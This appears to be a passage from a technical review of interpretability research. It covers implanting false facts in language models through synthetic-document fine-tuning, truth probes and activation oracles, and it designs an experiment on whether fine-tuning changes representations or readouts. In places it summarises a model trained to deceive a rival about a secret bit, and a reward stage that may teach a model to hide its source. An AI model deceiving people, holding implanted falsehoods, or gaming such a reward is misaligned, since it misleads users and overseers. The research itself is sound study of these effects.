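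To check whether the trained models were only pretending to accept false facts, Slocum and colleagues told the original model to pretend that one was true. It answered simple questions as if it were true, but dropped the pretence much more often when asked to examine its reasoning or when a wrong answer would cause real harm. In those cases, models trained on documents kept asserting subtle falsehoods, and falsehoods about events before the cutoff, far more often than the original model did.

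Less plausible facts were learned less deeply. The probability that the original model gave to the false answer predicted the depth fairly well (*r*² near 0.6 on most measures). The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a text that stated it.

### A truth probe fitted on unrelated statements

For the third criterion, Slocum and colleagues ran two probe tests. The standard one checks whether implanted claims look like true statements in general. They fitted a logistic regression to the edited model's layer 35 activations at the final token of each of 200 correct and incorrect answers about which category something belongs to, such as whether an airline is a company or an artist. None of the answers concerned the implanted facts.

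They then gave the model two-way multiple-choice questions about each implanted fact, completing each question once with the implanted answer and once with the true one. A question counted as a success for the implant only if the probe classed the implanted answer as true and the true answer as false. This is a simple test of coherence, but a fairly demanding one, since a probe that guessed at random on each answer would succeed only a quarter of the time.

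After the model was trained on documents, the probe classified most implanted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false. The exceptions were the most egregious implanted facts. But the probe gave much the same result for facts that appeared only in a system prompt, and the model abandoned those facts when challenged. A high score on this test therefore does not show that a belief will last.

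One possible explanation is that the probe detects which answer the model would currently give. It was fitted on correct and incorrect answers, and in ordinary use the model would usually choose the correct one. A further test fits this explanation. When the researchers repeated the probing with the instruction that the model should doubt what it had been taught, the rate fell more for prompted facts than for facts from documents, and the models' answers had shown the same pattern. The probe thus seems to track the model's state in one context. A reading from a single context can't measure robustness, which concerns what happens when the context changes.

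### A probe trained across 59 domains

The stricter test is for any shared sign that implanted falsehoods are false. Slocum and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents for 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 facts they had not implanted. Each fact, with its own set of questions, formed a domain. They fitted a linear probe at layer 15 to separate true from false statements in 59 of the 60 domains, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every domain.

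The standard probe was fitted without any implanted facts. The 59-domain probe was fitted on data that included many, always labelled by what is actually true, so fitting could find whatever distinguishes implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. The test comes close to Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity condition, because one direction has to work for every subject.

This probe recognised most of the implanted falsehoods as false. It failed on every fact dated after the knowledge cutoff and on three of the five dated before it. Slocum and colleagues describe those facts as linearly indiscriminable from genuine knowledge. This slightly overstates the evidence, because the probe could only find a direction that the other 59 domains shared. A direction specific to one fact might still separate it from genuine knowledge.

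The facts from after the cutoff are also weak evidence that training can overwrite knowledge, since there was nothing to overwrite. The researchers chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime, so the model often rated the false version as more likely even before training. The three facts from before the cutoff are more informative, because the pretraining data contradicted each of them. But there are only three, all tested in one fairly small model that was also trained on 39 other sets of documents. The standard test used a larger model and one fact at a time, so the choice of probe may not be the only reason the results differ.

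### Why a separable fact may still be believed

The probe could separate most of the implanted facts from real knowledge. This may mean that the model did not really believe them, but the probe may instead have detected traces of the training text. To prevent this, the researchers also implanted true facts using the same kind of generated documents, so that "learned from synthetic text" could not serve as a sign of falsehood. When they left the true facts out, the probe got better at catching falsehoods from before the cutoff, which suggests that synthetic documents do leave such a trace.

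The control can't remove traces left only by the documents about false facts. To look for these, Slocum and colleagues compared a probe of this kind with the features of a sparse autoencoder. Unsurprisingly, some of the features that pointed towards "false" respond to conspiracy theories and wrong claims about geography, but another responds to hypothetical scenarios, such as a baseball thrown at nearly the speed of light. Some of the features that pointed towards "true" respond to what is normal or conventional.

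The researchers traced this last result to the documents, which use words for surprise far more often than ordinary web text does. A document stating that bakers use 450°F often describes this as unexpected. A model trained on such documents could learn that the claim is both true and surprising, and a probe could then distinguish the claim from ordinary knowledge by the surprise alone. Similarly, one model's reasoning about cakes described 350°F as common advice but still settled on 450°F.

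Neither probe test addresses the use condition, which would take an intervention on the activations.

### Training a model to believe its prompt

Training on documents requires a new run for every set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that would accept any fact placed in a special field of its system prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, with each document's fact placed in that field, and tested it on facts that were not in the training data.

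A response counted as showing belief only if it acted on the fact and never mentioned the field or the prompt as its source, even in the reasoning before the answer. On simple questions, the share of responses that met this standard was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Under pushback, the trained model gave up its facts more often than models that were each trained on documents about a single fact. The test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the rates were lower on false claims from two public datasets.

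To look inside, Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an intermediate activation is pushing the model towards. A fixed matrix *J*_ℓ, fitted on the original model, carries the activation from layer ℓ to the final layer, and the model's own output step *U* turns the result into a score for every word:

$$\text{word scores} = U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell).$$

One experiment measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" came up as the model processed an answer based on a fact. In the original model, these words came up well above the baseline when the fact was false. In the prompt-trained model, a false fact in the special field scored about as low as a true one.

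As with any frozen probe, a low score could mean that the representation of falsity had moved. This is less likely because the same lens still picked up falsity words when models trained on documents about one false fact processed a different one. But the lens measures a push towards certain words, and training on thousands of documents that confidently state their facts could weaken that push without changing how the model represents truth.

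Sutradhar and Roger also added a reinforcement learning stage that rewarded the model for acting on the fact without citing its source. This raised the belief rate on several tests. But the reward was nearly the same as the measure of belief, and they warn that the model may simply have learned to stop mentioning the prompt.

### Grafting beliefs from a base model

An implanted fact may also look true because training has made the model more likely to treat invented things in general as real. *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect, which it calls reality drift, in models trained on documents about a fictitious company and its AI assistant. The documents were written to give the models an unusual behaviour, such as a strong concern for animal welfare. After training, the models treated the company as real, but they also became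 much more likely to accept invented names that appeared in none of the documents. For example, Qwen3-14B's probability that the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, is real rose from 3% to 53%.

Their remedy is grafting. They train on the documents at the base checkpoint, before post-training, and add the resulting change in the weights to the finished chat model:

$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \theta_{\text{chat}} + \Delta, \qquad \Delta = \theta_{\text{base, trained}} - \theta_{\text{base}}.$$

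They also fitted truth probes on the unmodified chat model, using statements about translations, numbers, cities and general knowledge. They then applied the frozen probes to sentences such as "Orrenhaus Labs exists in the real world". The table gives averages over four behaviours in Qwen3-14B.

| Measure | Original | Trained as a chat model | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the fictitious company and its assistant (answers, %) | 25 | 95 | 98 |
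| Gap between real and made-up names (answers, points) | 87 | 31 | 70 |
| Gap between real and made-up names (frozen probe, points) | 30 | 10 | 19 |
| Frozen probe's AUC, real against made-up and fictional names | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Frozen probe's AUC, unrelated statements | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The last row suggests that the general truth direction stayed roughly in place, so the smaller gap between real and made-up names probably reflects a real change, at least in part. With a generic system prompt before the unrelated statements, the frozen probe's AUC fell further, from 0.975 in the original model to 0.893 in the model trained as a chat model. Some of the apparent change could therefore come from an outdated probe, and measuring how much would require refitting it. The effect also varies between models. In Llama 3.3 70B, the AUC for real against made-up names hardly changed under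 either method.

Judging by the answers, made-up names had become more believable, but the probe mainly showed that real names had become less believable, falling from 76% to 60% in Qwen3-14B.

Reality drift complicates the standard truth probe, because training can make a claim look more like a true statement to the probe even if the model has learned nothing about that claim in particular. This is less of a problem for Slocum and colleagues' stricter test, which required probes to stay accurate on facts that nobody had implanted. In their main experiments, Slocum and colleagues also opened each document with a marker. When Nutter and colleagues tried this, it removed most of the drift but weakened the intended behaviour.

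A weight change learned on the base model can install a belief in the chat model only if the two models still process the relevant information in compatible ways. The success of grafting is therefore evidence that post-training preserves this compatibility, which fits the earlier finding that fine-tuning mostly leaves existing representations readable. But the compatibility had limits. When the researchers trained the base model on conversations containing bad medical advice, the graft produced no broad misbehaviour at its normal strength and needed about three times that strength to match ordinary fine-tuning.

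### When the instrument cannot report what it contains

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary words. It is much more flexible than a linear probe, but it can fail in ways a probe doesn't. Bersia and Gaintseva (*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, 2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to give hints about a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. They then trained oracles on the activations of different copies and asked each oracle for the secret word.

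Unexpectedly, oracles were worst at naming a model's secret word when they had been trained on a model with the same secret. For models trained only on the hinting game, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the word in 94% of cases. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret named it in 71%, and those trained on a model with the same secret in only 35%. The failure was specific to the word. On a model with two secrets, the "leaf" oracle gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. This is likely because an oracle learns to ignore a word that is in the background of every training example but is rarely the answer to a question.

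Linear probes on the fine-tuned models still identified the secret word with at least 98% accuracy, and probes inside the failing oracles also did far better than chance. These figures overstate how well the probes detect the word itself, because the same fine-tuned models supplied both training and test examples. A probe could identify the model by some other peculiarity and infer the word from that. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge this for the fine-tuned models, and the same objection applies to the probes inside the oracles. Even when every model had been given the same neutral reply, the probes were 100% accurate.

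The oracle trained on the original model provides better evidence because it named the word without ever having encountered these fine-tuned copies. In the failing oracles, removing the fine-tuned weights from layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of the right word more than removing them anywhere else. The information must have been available to these oracles, but their own training had changed how they used it to produce an answer. An oracle's failure to name a concept is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

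### Is there a ground truth about what a model believes?

All these tests would be easier to interpret if researchers had a model whose beliefs they knew for certain. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) once hoped to make one by implanting a belief, but concluded in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this doesn't avoid the problem. Researchers have to check whether the implant worked with the same questions and probes they would use on any other model. An implanted fact therefore can't validate a truth probe unless the behavioural evidence for the belief is already convincing without the probe.

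They also doubt that prompts leave beliefs unchanged. When they told Google's Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They take this as a sign that a plausible prompt can change what a model believes for as long as the prompt is there. If so, the model's beliefs may have changed with its instructions, and the standard truth probe may have been right to classify prompted facts as true. Prompted and trained beliefs would then differ in how long they last, but need not differ in kind at any given moment.

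What a probe can show also depends on what a belief is. On a representational view, a system believes something only if it has an internal structure that represents it, so if every possible probe failed to find one, that would be strong evidence against the belief. Smith and colleagues instead follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, holding that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps to predict what the system does. They allow that an explicit representation might be enough for belief, but they don't require one.

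This view has its own difficulty with language models. Inferring what an animal believes from its behaviour requires knowing what it wants, which is usually food or safety. Nobody knows what a language model wants, if anything, so the same behaviour can fit several combinations of beliefs and goals. In a conversation, the model only talks, so there is also little other behaviour to check its statements against. Giving it a task with consequences, such as programming an oven, provides a better check than asking it about cakes.

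Even with good behavioural evidence, the question may have no single answer. The model that calculated with an inverse cube law and then rejected that law in someone else's text did not consistently act as if either law were true. We can predict what it will do in each kind of task, and on Dennett's account there may be no further fact about which law it believes.

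## How should a test be designed to separate a changed representation from a changed readout?

An invented category makes a cleaner test case than a false fact, because nothing in pretraining contradicts it. Suppose we teach a language model the word "plim", meaning either an animal smaller than a suitcase or a man-made object larger than one. A mouse and a bus are plims, but a horse and a spoon are not. The rule combines two properties that the model almost certainly represents already, and no existing word names the category. The model could learn it by changing how it represents mice and buses, or by using its old representation of them in a new way.

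Probes and patching may not be enough to tell whether training changed the representation or the readout. Repeating the training with parts of the network frozen helps, because then only the representation or only the readout can change. This approach comes largely from work on image classifiers.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used pictures of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds. Most training pictures showed waterbirds over water and landbirds over land. The table gives accuracy for the worst group, which is the combination of bird and background (or, on grey backgrounds, the type of bird) that the network classified least accurately.

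| Training pictures with the usual background | Ordinary test pictures (%) | Birds on plain grey (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94 |

The networks could recognise the birds about equally well in all three cases, but a misleading background often outweighed the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues then replaced the last layer and trained only the new one, on a small set with equal numbers of images from each group. On the standard version of the benchmark, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Because no other layer changed, the whole gain came from the readout.

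These networks were pretrained on a large image collection, which may be where they learned about birds. But the result also held for small networks trained from scratch on pictures with a digit in the top half and a second image below. In one version, the top digit predicted the label in every training picture. Worst-group accuracy was then 0%, but a linear probe could still decode the second image if it showed a digit or a piece of clothing. The probe was much less successful when the second image was a photograph of a car or truck.

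Retraining only the last layer has limits. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained it on images with scrambled textures, the share of decisions based on shape instead of texture rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training a whole network on those images produced a share of 81.4%.

An experiment that compares training the last layer with training the whole network also has to use the same examples for both, because the choice of data can affect the result. Earlier studies had found that retraining the last layer helped even on data as unbalanced as the original. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, traced the gain to better group balance in the retraining data and found no gain when the balance matched the original data.

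### When fine-tuning distorts features

Training every layer can also make a network worse. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways of adapting pretrained image networks, testing the networks on images like the training images and on ten sets of images that differed from them. (This Kumar is not the critic of probe-based concept removal.)

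| Layers trained | Similar images (%) | Different images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Last only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Last first, then all | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Their explanation is easiest to see in a network with a single feature, *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂, which the last layer multiplies by *v*. Let the correct output be 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂, and suppose pretraining has produced *b* = (1, 1). In the fine-tuning data, *x*₂ is always 0. Training *v* alone gives *v* = 2, which is correct for every input. If we train *v* and *b* together, starting from *v* = 0, then *b*₁ changes but *b*₂ doesn't, because *b*₂ has no effect on the loss when *x*₂ = 0. With very small steps, *v*² − *b*₁² keeps its initial value of −1, and training ends when *vb*₁ = 2:

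$$v \approx 1.25, \qquad b \approx (1.60,\, 1), \qquad \text{output} \approx 2x_1 + 1.25x_2.$$

The network is right on all the training data but wrong whenever *x*₂ is not 0. The readout has adapted to a feature that changed for only some inputs.

In real networks, the evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the loss of accuracy. On one dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of similar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of different images by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction but small. Training the last layer first reduced both distances to about 0.001.

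*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) argues that training the last layer first only delays the distortion, and that a network with frozen inner layers cannot learn a task that needs new features. Distortion also seems to depend on the model. *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning did worse than a classifier on frozen features in 28 of 109 conditions. Full fine-tuning lowered one model's accuracy in 19 of 24 conditions and raised another's in 19 of 25.

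Kumar and colleagues' explanation assumes that the last layer starts from random or zero weights. A language model that answers "yes" or "no" already has a trained output layer, so training might distort its representations less. Measuring the activations on inputs unlike the training data is still worthwhile, because a mismatch between representation and readout would show there.

### Stating the claim and preparing the data

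The plim experiment should begin with a claim that specifies the layer, the position and what "changed" means. For a 32-layer model, the claim might be that training makes the category linearly decodable after layer 16 at the last token of the item's name, which would be a change in format rather than in geometry or use.

Researchers should also decide in advance which results would support which conclusion. In *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), for example, probes for a hidden state performed at chance in networks trained by reinforcement learning, whatever the architecture. The researchers considered two explanations, a weak training algorithm and too sparse a reward, and specified in advance which result would support each. A stronger algorithm raised the probe scores, so they withdrew their claim that sparse rewards cannot teach a network to represent the state.

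We could collect 1,200 names, 300 for each combination of animal or object and small or large, and use a third for fine-tuning, a third for fitting probes and a third for testing. The category is the XOR of "animal" and "large", so with equal numbers in each combination, neither property alone predicts the label. If the activations encoded each property as 0 or 1 and contained nothing else, every linear probe for the category would have an AUC of exactly 0.5. Word counts wouldn't predict the label either, because the test names are new.

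The prompt gives the item's name before asking whether the item is a plim, so the activation at the name cannot depend on the question. If training changes that activation, it has changed how the model processes the item, whatever question follows. In a second version, the question comes first, so the model can prepare its answer while processing the name.

If plims always get the answer "yes", a probe near the end of the prompt may detect the answer instead of the category. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how misleading this can be. Jayabahu used a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Gemma-2-9B was trained by reinforcement learning until it always deceived the rival. A probe for the true bit, fitted only on conversations with the ally, had an AUC of 0.006 in conversations with the rival.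 With the ally, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so the probe could fit either one. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. Although it also had about twice as many examples, its score shows that the true bit was still linearly decodable.

In the plim experiment, half the prompts should therefore tell the model to answer "yes" if the item is a plim, and the other half should tell it to answer "no" if it is one. Experimenters should fit and test probes on both halves together.

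### Probing before training

We first fit probes on the base model for the category and for each of its two properties, at the name and at the last position of the prompt. The base model was not trained on plims, but the category could still be linearly decodable, as Marks found for arbitrary XORs. If it isn't, we have no useful category probe to freeze, but we can still freeze the probes for "animal" and "large" and use them to track whether the representations of those properties change.

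The test should also give the base model the questions with the definition of a plim in the prompt. If it does well, it can already combine the two properties when given the definition, and training only has to make it do so without it.

With 200 plims and 200 other items in the test set, Hai and Li's formula gives the AUC a standard deviation of 0.029 at chance. A probe must then have a true AUC of about 0.57 to pass a 5% test four times out of five. Using several wordings of each prompt would not change these figures much, because the number of names stays the same.

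### Six training runs

We train six versions of the same base model. In three of them we train every layer, and we compare their labels as in Laubrock's training study.

| Version | What can change | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Full | all layers | correct |
| Shuffled | all layers | random, but constant for each name |
| Unrelated | all layers | whether the name contains an "e" |
| Output only | the step from the final activation to word scores | correct |
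| Upper | layers 17 to 32 and the output step | correct |
| Lower | layers 1 to 16 | correct |

If training on shuffled labels or an unrelated question changes the activations as much as training on correct labels does, the change has little to do with plims.

In the upper version, the output activations of layer 16 stay the same, so anything the model learns is a new readout at that cut. In the lower version, the readout stays the same, so anything the model learns must come from new activations. The output-only version is the strictest because no activations change. It can use only the prompts that ask for "yes" if the item is a plim. With both kinds of prompt, the right word is the XOR of the category and the instruction, which a linear output step can't compute from those two features alone. The output-only version should therefore be compared with a full version trained on the same half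 of the prompts.

Poor results from the upper version are hard to interpret on their own, since upper layers often learn less than lower ones. *DiaBlo* (2025) fine-tuned eight layers of Llama3-8B at a time and tested it on school mathematics problems:

| Layers trained | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0–7 | 60.67 |
| 8–15 | 58.92 |
| 16–23 | 40.47 |
| 24–31 | 31.63 |

The pattern also appears outside mathematics. *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) found that training only the last 5 of Qwen2-7B's 28 layers taught it little, while training the first 23 worked about as well as training all 28. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), preference training of Llama3.1-8B gave limited gains in the top layers and substantial gains in the bottom layers.

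To check that training the upper layers works, we need a task they should be able to learn. Results from Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, suggest one. They trained one block of an image network at a time. When they reversed the labels, so that class 0 became class 9 and so on, training the last layer worked best. When they corrupted the images, training the first block worked best and beat training the whole network by almost 3 points on average. For a language model, we could swap "yes" and "no" in questions about a familiar category to test the version with trained upper layers, and misspell the names to test the version with trained lower layers. If the upper-layer version can't learn the swapped answers, we can't conclude anything from its failure on plims.

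These restricted runs show which changes are sufficient, but training all the layers together may change the lower ones even where a new readout would have been enough. The network trained without restrictions therefore needs its own measurements.

### Measuring and intervening

After training, we score the answers by the log-odds of "yes" against "no", corrected for the instruction, and report accuracy separately for each of the four combinations. A model that has learned only that small animals are plims will get three of the four right, which could be mistaken for partial success.

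After training, we apply the frozen probes and fit new ones with the same procedure as before, both at the name and at the last position. We can also apply the new probes to the base model. If a new probe works there too, its direction already encoded the category before training.

A gap between the frozen and refitted probes can appear even when the model has not changed. Jayabahu tested Llama-3.1-8B with 14 system prompts, keeping its weights fixed. Probes refitted for each prompt, using only conversations with the ally, had AUCs from 0.080 to 1.000 in conversations with the rival. A single frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. In the most extreme case, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same conversations, although both scored perfectly on conversations with the ally. The reliability of a refitted probe therefore depends on the data used to fit it, which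 is another reason to include both kinds of instruction. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) notes that a probe used as a training target is no longer an independent measure.

We exchange activations between the base model and the full version to find out which changes affect the answers. We do this at the name and the later positions, over several layers and in both directions. We also stitch the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of the other, though a drop in performance after stitching may only mean that the two parts are incompatible. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) swapped blocks of layers between base and fine-tuned models and found that performance fell when the block was early or late, but sometimes rose slightly when it was in the middle.

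The XOR rule allows a more specific intervention. In the full version, we take the activation for "mouse" and replace its component along the "large" direction with the one from "horse". If the model applies the rule, its answer should change from plim to not plim. Replacing the same component for "spoon" with the one from "bus" should change the answer from not plim to plim. A direction that only makes "plim" more likely would push both answers the same way. We use random directions as a control. If we erase a property instead, we have to refit the probe afterwards, as Jiang recommends.

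### New items, new models and longer training

*LECAT* (2026), a framework for testing how language models learn categories, distinguishes between memorised associations, generalisation to unseen cases and the use of context. For plims, these can be tested with names from the training set, new names, and descriptions that change the answer. A bus is a plim, but a toy bus isn't, because it is small. A model that has attached the label to the word "bus" will wrongly classify the toy bus as a plim.

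Repeating the fine-tuning with different random seeds is necessary but may not be enough. Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of their pretrained models fourteen times each. Except in borderline models, the results varied much less between fine-tuning runs of the same model than between pretrained models. The experiment should therefore use several base models that differ only in their pretraining seed. Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M are each publicly available in ten such versions, though models this small may not be able to identify which animals fit in a suitcase.

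Measurements should begin before the network's answers change and continue long after they settle, because Luo and colleagues found that changes in the representation and the readout can be orders of magnitude apart in training time. Training the network at two learning rates would help separate changes driven by the new labels from slow drift.

### From results to conclusions

All the numbers in this table are invented. Each is the AUC, on new names, of a probe for the category after layer 16, at the last token of the name. A dash means the base model had no successful probe to freeze.

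| Answers, full version | Refitted probe | Frozen probe after training | Answers, upper version | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 → 0.95 | 0.85 → 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.94 | The readout changed, if patching the name transfers little |
| 0.50 → 0.95 | 0.52 → 0.93 | — | 0.58 | The representation changed, and the answers depend on it if patching the name transfers the gain |
| 0.50 → 0.95 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | Ambiguous: a new readout was enough, but the probe had no room to improve; compare margins and patch the name |
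| 0.50 → 0.95 | 0.85 → 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.94 | Ambiguous: the geometry changed, perhaps without affecting the answers |
| 0.50 → 0.95 | 0.52 → 0.53 | — | 0.93 | Ambiguous: later layers may compute the category, or the probe may have missed it |
| 0.50 → 0.52 | 0.52 → 0.90 | — | 0.51 | The representation changed, but the readout doesn't use it |
| 0.50 → 0.51 (0.99 on trained names) | 0.52 → 0.53 | — | 0.51 | The model memorised the names |
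| 0.50 → 0.51 (same on trained names) | 0.52 → 0.53 | — | 0.51 | The training failed; strengthen it before drawing conclusions |

In the row where the frozen probe falls to 0.55 and the refitted one stays at 0.86, the category is as decodable as before but lies along a different direction. If the same frozen probe also falls to 0.57 in the version trained on the letter "e", the change in direction is probably a side effect of fine-tuning on this format. The upper version reached 0.94 without any such change at layer 16, so learning the category didn't require it.

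The changed representation could still matter in the full version, whose upper layers may have adapted to it. To check, we stitch the base model's lower layers to the full version's upper layers. If the hybrid scores 0.93, the new readout works on the old activations, and we can attribute the improvement to the readout. If it scores 0.55, the representation has changed in a way the new readout depends on, even though a different readout could have worked without that change.

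In the row where the category probes fail before and after training, the network still answers correctly for new names, so it must be computing the category somewhere. Suppose the frozen probes for "animal" and "large" still score 0.97 and 0.94. The simplest explanation is that layer 16 supplies the two properties and later layers combine them. The upper version supports this, because it reached 0.93 with the original activations. A new readout was therefore enough at this cut, and there is no sign that the category's format changed.

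If the upper version had scored 0.60 instead, after passing its check with swapped answers, the same probe results would lead to the opposite conclusion, that the full version had probably changed its activations at layer 16 in a way the probe missed. With 400 test names, an observed AUC of 0.53 does not exclude a true value of 0.57, and a nonlinear encoding could be much stronger than that. We would need more names, a nonlinear probe and patching results to choose between these possibilities.

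### What the design cannot settle

When both halves of the network change and each works only with the other, Zhou's interaction term will be large, and there is no correct way to divide the improvement between them. The result also depends on where the network is cut. If the network learns to combine "animal" and "large" at layer 20, a cut at layer 16 will correctly show a new readout, and a cut at layer 24 may correctly show a new representation.

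If the version that trains only the upper layers fails, that doesn't prove the old activations were inadequate, because some setting of those layers might have solved the task even though training didn't find it. The check with swapped answers makes this less likely, but swapping two words is easier than learning an XOR.

The plim category also makes a changed readout an unusually likely explanation, because the model already represents both of the properties that define it. A concept that can't be built from properties the model already represents might require the representation to change. So the result for plims would not show what happens when post-training changes a model's answers about honesty or harm, where researchers can't write down the rule or produce examples that balance every other property.
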